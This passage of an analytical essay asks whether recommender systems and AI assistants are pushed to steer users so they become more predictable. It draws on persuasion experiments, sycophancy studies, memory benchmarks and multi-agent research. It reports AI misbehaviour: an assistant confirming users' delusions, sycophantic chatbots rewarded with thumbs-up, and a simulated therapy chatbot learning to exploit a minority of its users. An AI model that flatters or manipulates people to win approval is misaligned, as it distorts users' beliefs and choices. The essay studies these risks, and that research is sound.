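A recommendation can also start a change that a person then makes her own. *Recommended Selves* (2026) discusses two people whose feeds led them to ask whether they might be bisexual. They had to answer that question for themselves rather than accept an algorithm's suggestion. A study comparing their clicks before and after would record a change caused by the feed, but it would be a mistake to treat the whole change as something the platform did to them.

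People also change for reasons unrelated to any feed, which makes slow steering less worthwhile for a platform. In the earlier example, a platform needed 200 recommendations to recover the clicks it gave up to change a user's tastes. If she has a baby or takes up climbing after 150, the taste the platform encouraged may disappear before it has recovered those clicks. In that case, the platform would have done better to keep learning what she liked, which the TikTok accounts suggest can take only a few hundred videos.

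## Do scale, long deployment and more capable agents make weak pressure strong?

Scale makes a small influence on people matter more to society, but it adds little to a predictor's incentive to exert that influence. Long deployment can turn a weak push into a large change only if the effects last, and most of the persuasion effects that researchers have followed up faded within months. More capable assistants are a better reason to expect strong pressure, because they can shape what people do in many more ways. But most of them are trained on ratings or task success, which need not reward making people predictable.

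### A million people and a tiny reward

Suppose a platform with a billion users lowers everyone's chance of clicking on health warnings from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Each time it shows everyone a warning, a million fewer people click on it, which could matter a great deal. The predictor's average squared error falls only from 0.0900 to 0.0892, and would fall by the same amount with a thousand users. Training minimises an average, so the number of users cancels out. Minimising total error instead would not favour steering over learning, because every gain from learning would grow in the same proportion.

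The firm's own interest does grow with scale. An improvement that adds 0.1 percent to revenue is worth $100,000 a year to a firm with $100 million in revenue and $100 million a year to one with $100 billion, while the engineers who find it may cost much the same. This is why Kuaishou cares about a gain of 0.02 percent in retention. But scale makes steering attractive only when the firm can sell the result, and a firm that earns money from clicks gains little from a slightly smaller prediction error.

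Chatbots can also do a lot of harm for very little reward. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 percent of conversations, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this or related harms were more likely than usual to get a thumbs-up.

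Suppose, for illustration, that the severe cases get a thumbs-up 10 percentage points more often. They would raise the rate across all conversations by less than 0.01 points, which would hardly affect a firm's choice between two versions. But a model that could recognise these conversations would increase its chance of a thumbs-up by the full 10 points in each one. The simulated therapy chatbot learned to exploit a small minority of its users in much the same way.

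### How a small push adds up

A platform can keep pushing for years. Suppose it moves some behaviour by *a* percentage points each month, and a share *k* of the accumulated effect fades each month. Then

effect next month = (1 − k) × effect this month + a

If none of the effect fades, a push of 0.1 points a month adds up to 12 points in ten years. If 5 percent of the accumulated effect fades each month, it levels off at 0.1/0.05 = 2 points, where the monthly loss equals the monthly push.

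| Share that fades each month | Effect after one year | Effect after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 points | 12 points |
| 5 percent | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 17 percent | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 60 percent | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

After a year, the push that will reach 12 points is only 0.3 points ahead of the one that will stop at 2. Even a year-long experiment could easily miss that difference. Researchers can learn more by ending the treatment and measuring how much of its effect remains.

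Fading also weakens the incentive. If a single push makes someone slightly easier to predict, and a fraction k of that effect fades each month, the total benefit is 1/k times the first month's benefit. That is 20 times if 5 percent fades each month, but less than twice if 60 percent does. Even this benefit may go to a later model rather than the one that did the pushing, because a platform may run for ten years while its engineers replace the model many times. The firm would notice the advantage only if it kept different versions running on separate groups of users for long enough.

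### How fast does persuasion fade?

Some of the best measurements come from experiments in which chatbots tried to change people's political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer follow-up of 2,782 people, after 5 to 10 months (median 10). The average effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

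If effects fade at a constant rate, the first result implies a loss of about 60 percent a month and the second a loss of about 17 percent. The last two rows of the table use these rates, and in both, a push of 0.1 points a month never adds up to more than 0.6 points.

But the effect probably doesn't fade at a constant rate. If 60 percent faded every month, only about 0.01 percent would remain after ten months, whereas the later experiments found about a seventh. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of an effect fades quickly while a small part lasts much longer. If a seventh of every push never faded, a push of 0.1 points a month would leave about 1.7 points after ten years, and the total would keep growing. The 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the ten-year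 total could be from about 0.4 to 3 points. It could also be lower, since what remained after ten months may still fade over ten years.

Both follow-ups concern political opinions after one or a few conversations. Recommenders may differ, and the evidence on them is mixed. The effects of Spotify's personalised shelf shrank quickly, while people who switched off X's algorithm showed no sign of drifting back. Neither experiment gives a monthly rate. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects they found.

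In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did study repeated use. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. One chatbot was sycophantic and affirmed whatever the user thought, while a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides.

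People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted throughout the three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether these effects would grow or level off over months or years.

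The more often someone uses an assistant, the more chances it has to influence her, so the monthly push could grow, which the formula above doesn't allow for. Sharma and colleagues make a related argument that repeated episodes compound, because a person who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in situations that reflect them. They studied single conversations, so they couldn't test this. But some consequences outlast the influence that caused them. If an assistant talks someone into resigning, she will still be out of a job when her doubts return.

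### How persuasive is conversational AI?

In the 2025 experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue for an average of nine minutes. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Slanted video recommendations moved opinions by the equivalent of at most 5 points in the experiments on a site like YouTube, but those experiments compared two sets of recommendations and covered different issues.

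Bigger models were more persuasive, but later training and instructions often mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training adds 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that seem to have differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Models told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving models information about the individual user added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

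The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a conversation would change the person's mind. The system used this model to score at least 12 candidate replies and chose the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points for open-source models with basic training in conversation, but only about 0.6 for models that companies had already trained extensively.

The reward model predicts people, and its accuracy made the chatbot better at steering them. But nothing rewarded either system for making people easier to predict, so this is not an example of Russell's worry, which is that systems might steer people in order to predict them better.

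The 2026 experiments compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average change in opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Lead of the AI |
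|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. This raised their effect to 9.7 points, but the AI still led by 4.1. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

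Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much it can say. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered everyone a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect.

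These results show what AI can do when somebody asks it to persuade a paid participant who is willing to talk. The political conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that this much engagement is hard to reproduce elsewhere.

### Does a better persuader make people more predictable?

Persuasion can make people much harder to predict. Among people who at first opposed the position their partner argued for, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI. A forecaster who knows only that someone began as an opponent can be certain before the conversation that the person doesn't support the position. Afterwards, opponents are split almost evenly, so the forecaster's squared error is about 0.25. Human persuaders convinced 24 to 34 percent of opponents, for an error of 0.18 to 0.22. If an AI convinced 90 percent, the error would fall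 to 0.09. Greater persuasive power therefore makes opponents less predictable until it converts half of them, and more predictable after that.

Agreeing with users would be a better way to make them predictable than trying to change their minds. Strengthening a view takes less influence than reversing it, and it makes people more likely to act as they were already inclined to. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which people held more extreme political views after a single conversation with a sycophantic AI. In one of their own experiments, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. An assistant that learns from people's approval could therefore make them more predictable by accident, though neither study measured whether users became more predictable.

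### Assistants that remember

Many assistants now store notes about a user and retrieve them in later conversations. These notes help the assistant learn about her, but they can also change what she does. Suppose she once mentions that she dislikes flying. A year later she asks for holiday ideas, and the assistant suggests only places she can reach by train. She picks one, so the note seems right, even if she would now have been happy to fly.

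Researchers have begun to test for similar errors. *PersistBench* (2026) defines "memory-induced sycophancy" as a failure in which stored information leads an assistant to defer to a user's beliefs when the question calls for a neutral, factual answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) examines how a past belief, preference or decision affects a new task that requires facts or more recent information. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), several models agreed with users more when given a memory profile. Llama 4 Scout did not, possibly because it was bad at building profiles.

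Even without a reward for predictability, an assistant that relies too much on old notes will treat people as more consistent than they are, and some of them may go along with it. Memory could also make deliberate steering easier to learn. A firm with a record of what an assistant said in March and what the user did in June has the data it would need to attribute slow effects to the assistant. But there is no evidence yet that memory makes an assistant much more persuasive. The small gains from personalisation in the 2025 experiments came from a few facts about each person and their stated reasons for a view, rather than from months of conversations.

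### What assistants get credit for

Developers usually first train a language model to predict a large body of text, much of it written by people. The text already exists, so the model can't reduce its prediction loss by changing the writers. Later models may train on text that earlier ones influenced or wrote. That text could be easier to predict, though partly because models wrote some of it.

The next stage commonly uses people's judgements of the model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one such system, based on the "love reactions" that users gave to an assistant's replies. The engineers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a love reaction. They then trained the assistant to write replies that scored highly on this model and on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

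Each half of this system lacks something it would need to learn Russell's strategy. Training rewards the first model for accuracy, but it learns from reactions users have already given, which it can't influence. The assistant can influence users, but it is rewarded for getting more love reactions, not for predicting them more accurately. If these reactions are rare, making them more common also makes them harder to predict, as with clicks.

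Optimising over longer conversations could reward an assistant for effects that take longer to appear. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) tests a method that optimises a simulated user's satisfaction with a whole five-turn conversation as well as with single replies. It did best over the whole conversation for both kinds of simulated user, a child and an expert, while other methods did well for only one. Five turns are too few to show how people change over months, and the reward was still satisfaction.

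### When the assistant decides

An assistant that acts for someone can make her behaviour more predictable without changing her. Suppose a shopper buys four brands of coffee equally often, in no particular order. A forecaster will guess her next purchase correctly a quarter of the time. If she leaves the choice to an assistant that picks the same brand nine times out of ten, the forecaster can be right 90 percent of the time. Her tastes haven't changed, and she would go back to varied purchases if she did her own shopping.

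In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers had AI agents shop 1,000 times in each of several product categories, shuffling the products' positions each time. The products with the largest market share varied by model. A seller who knows which model shops for a customer may therefore need to know less about the customer. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that superficial cues can easily sway agents' choices. This could make purchases easier for a page's designer to predict and control, but harder to predict for outsiders who can't see the cues.

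People delegate personal matters too. Sharma and colleagues found conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges in which Claude wrote romantic messages, including emojis, and advised users on when to send them. The users seemed to send them with few or no changes. A model that writes someone's message doesn't need to predict what she would have written. Some users later regretted messages that didn't feel like their own. The researchers found signs of actual harm from delegated actions in 0.018 percent of conversations, but they could see it only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation.

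Delegation creates pressure to steer users if training counts a decision as a success whenever the user accepts it. The assistant can then do better by learning what the user wants, or by presenting its guess so that the user is unlikely to object. Avoiding objections becomes easier if the user loses confidence or practice in judging for herself. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study, people's accuracy on new items fell after they had used a chatbot to judge earlier ones. It dropped by 7.7 percentage points from one session to the next, compared with 3.5 points for judgements they made before using the chatbot. The researchers suspect short-term dependence on the chatbot, but tiredness could also explain the drop.

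### Less error left to remove

A better predictor has less error left to remove by steering people. If it predicts everyone perfectly, changing them can't improve its accuracy. But if its predictions are still imperfect, better information can make a small push more valuable.

Suppose a platform can move each person's chance of clicking by up to 2 percentage points. As it learns more, it can split the same users into two equal groups whose chances of clicking are further apart.

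| Click chances the platform can tell apart | Error left | Most that the push can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent for everyone | 0.2500 | 0.0004 |
| 30 and 70 percent | 0.2100 | 0.0084 |
| 10 and 90 percent | 0.0900 | 0.0164 |
| 2 and 98 percent | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| 0 and 100 percent | 0 | 0 |

The push removes more error as the platform gets better at distinguishing people who rarely click from people who usually do, because it can then push both groups further in the direction they already lean. In the third row, the same push removes 41 times as much error as in the first, even though the total error is much smaller. The gain disappears only when the platform can predict people almost perfectly.

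Learning still accounts for most of the drop in error in this example. Moving from the first row to the third removes 0.16, about ten times what the push then removes. Pushing people may also get harder as they become almost fully predictable, since someone who clicks on 2 percent of items may be doing so by accident.

### When knowing a partner replaces steering it

A system may also benefit from predictable people when its training rewards only success at a task. Wang, Shih and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021), using simulated agents that had to work with or around a partner whose strategy could change between rounds. In one task, a fast car had to overtake a slow one. If the fast car moved into the left lane early enough, the slow driver would move right in the next round, so the two could settle into a convention.

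The researchers gave one agent a reward for success at the task plus a bonus for keeping its partner's strategy the same between rounds. This agent learned to stabilise its partners, and in the driving task it was the only one that learned to avoid all collisions. Agents trained on the task reward alone mostly failed to learn to stabilise their partners, even where a predictable partner would have helped them in the long run. One of these agents, which modelled how its partner would respond, began to stabilise its partner in a communication task, but it received less reward while doing so and stopped.

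Another agent could see its partner's true strategy. In two tasks, one of them with a robot arm, it did about as well as the agent with the bonus without needing to stabilise its partner. This directly supports the idea that better prediction can replace steering. But in the communication task, the agent with the bonus did much better, because the agent that could see the strategy still had to work out what its partner's changing messages meant. In a task with infinitely many possible strategies, the agent that could see them learned to stabilise its partner anyway. All the partners were programs whose rules made it possible to stabilise them, and people may be harder to stabilise.

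Greater capability raises the pressure on people to become predictable when a system can strengthen their existing habits, training credits it for what they do later, and the remaining variation in their behavior still hurts its performance. Greater capability lowers the pressure when the system can adapt to that variation instead. If training gives no credit for predictability, directly or through a task, a more capable system may change people a great deal without making them easier to predict.

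A capable system can also be easier to restrain. In their test of reordered YouTube suggestions, Ghasemian and colleagues also told three language models to broaden the range of topics and political views and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down the list. All three made such videos substantially less prominent, and their lists still matched people's interests better than YouTube's own order did. The match was closer without these instructions, so a firm that wants this protection has to give up some personalisation.
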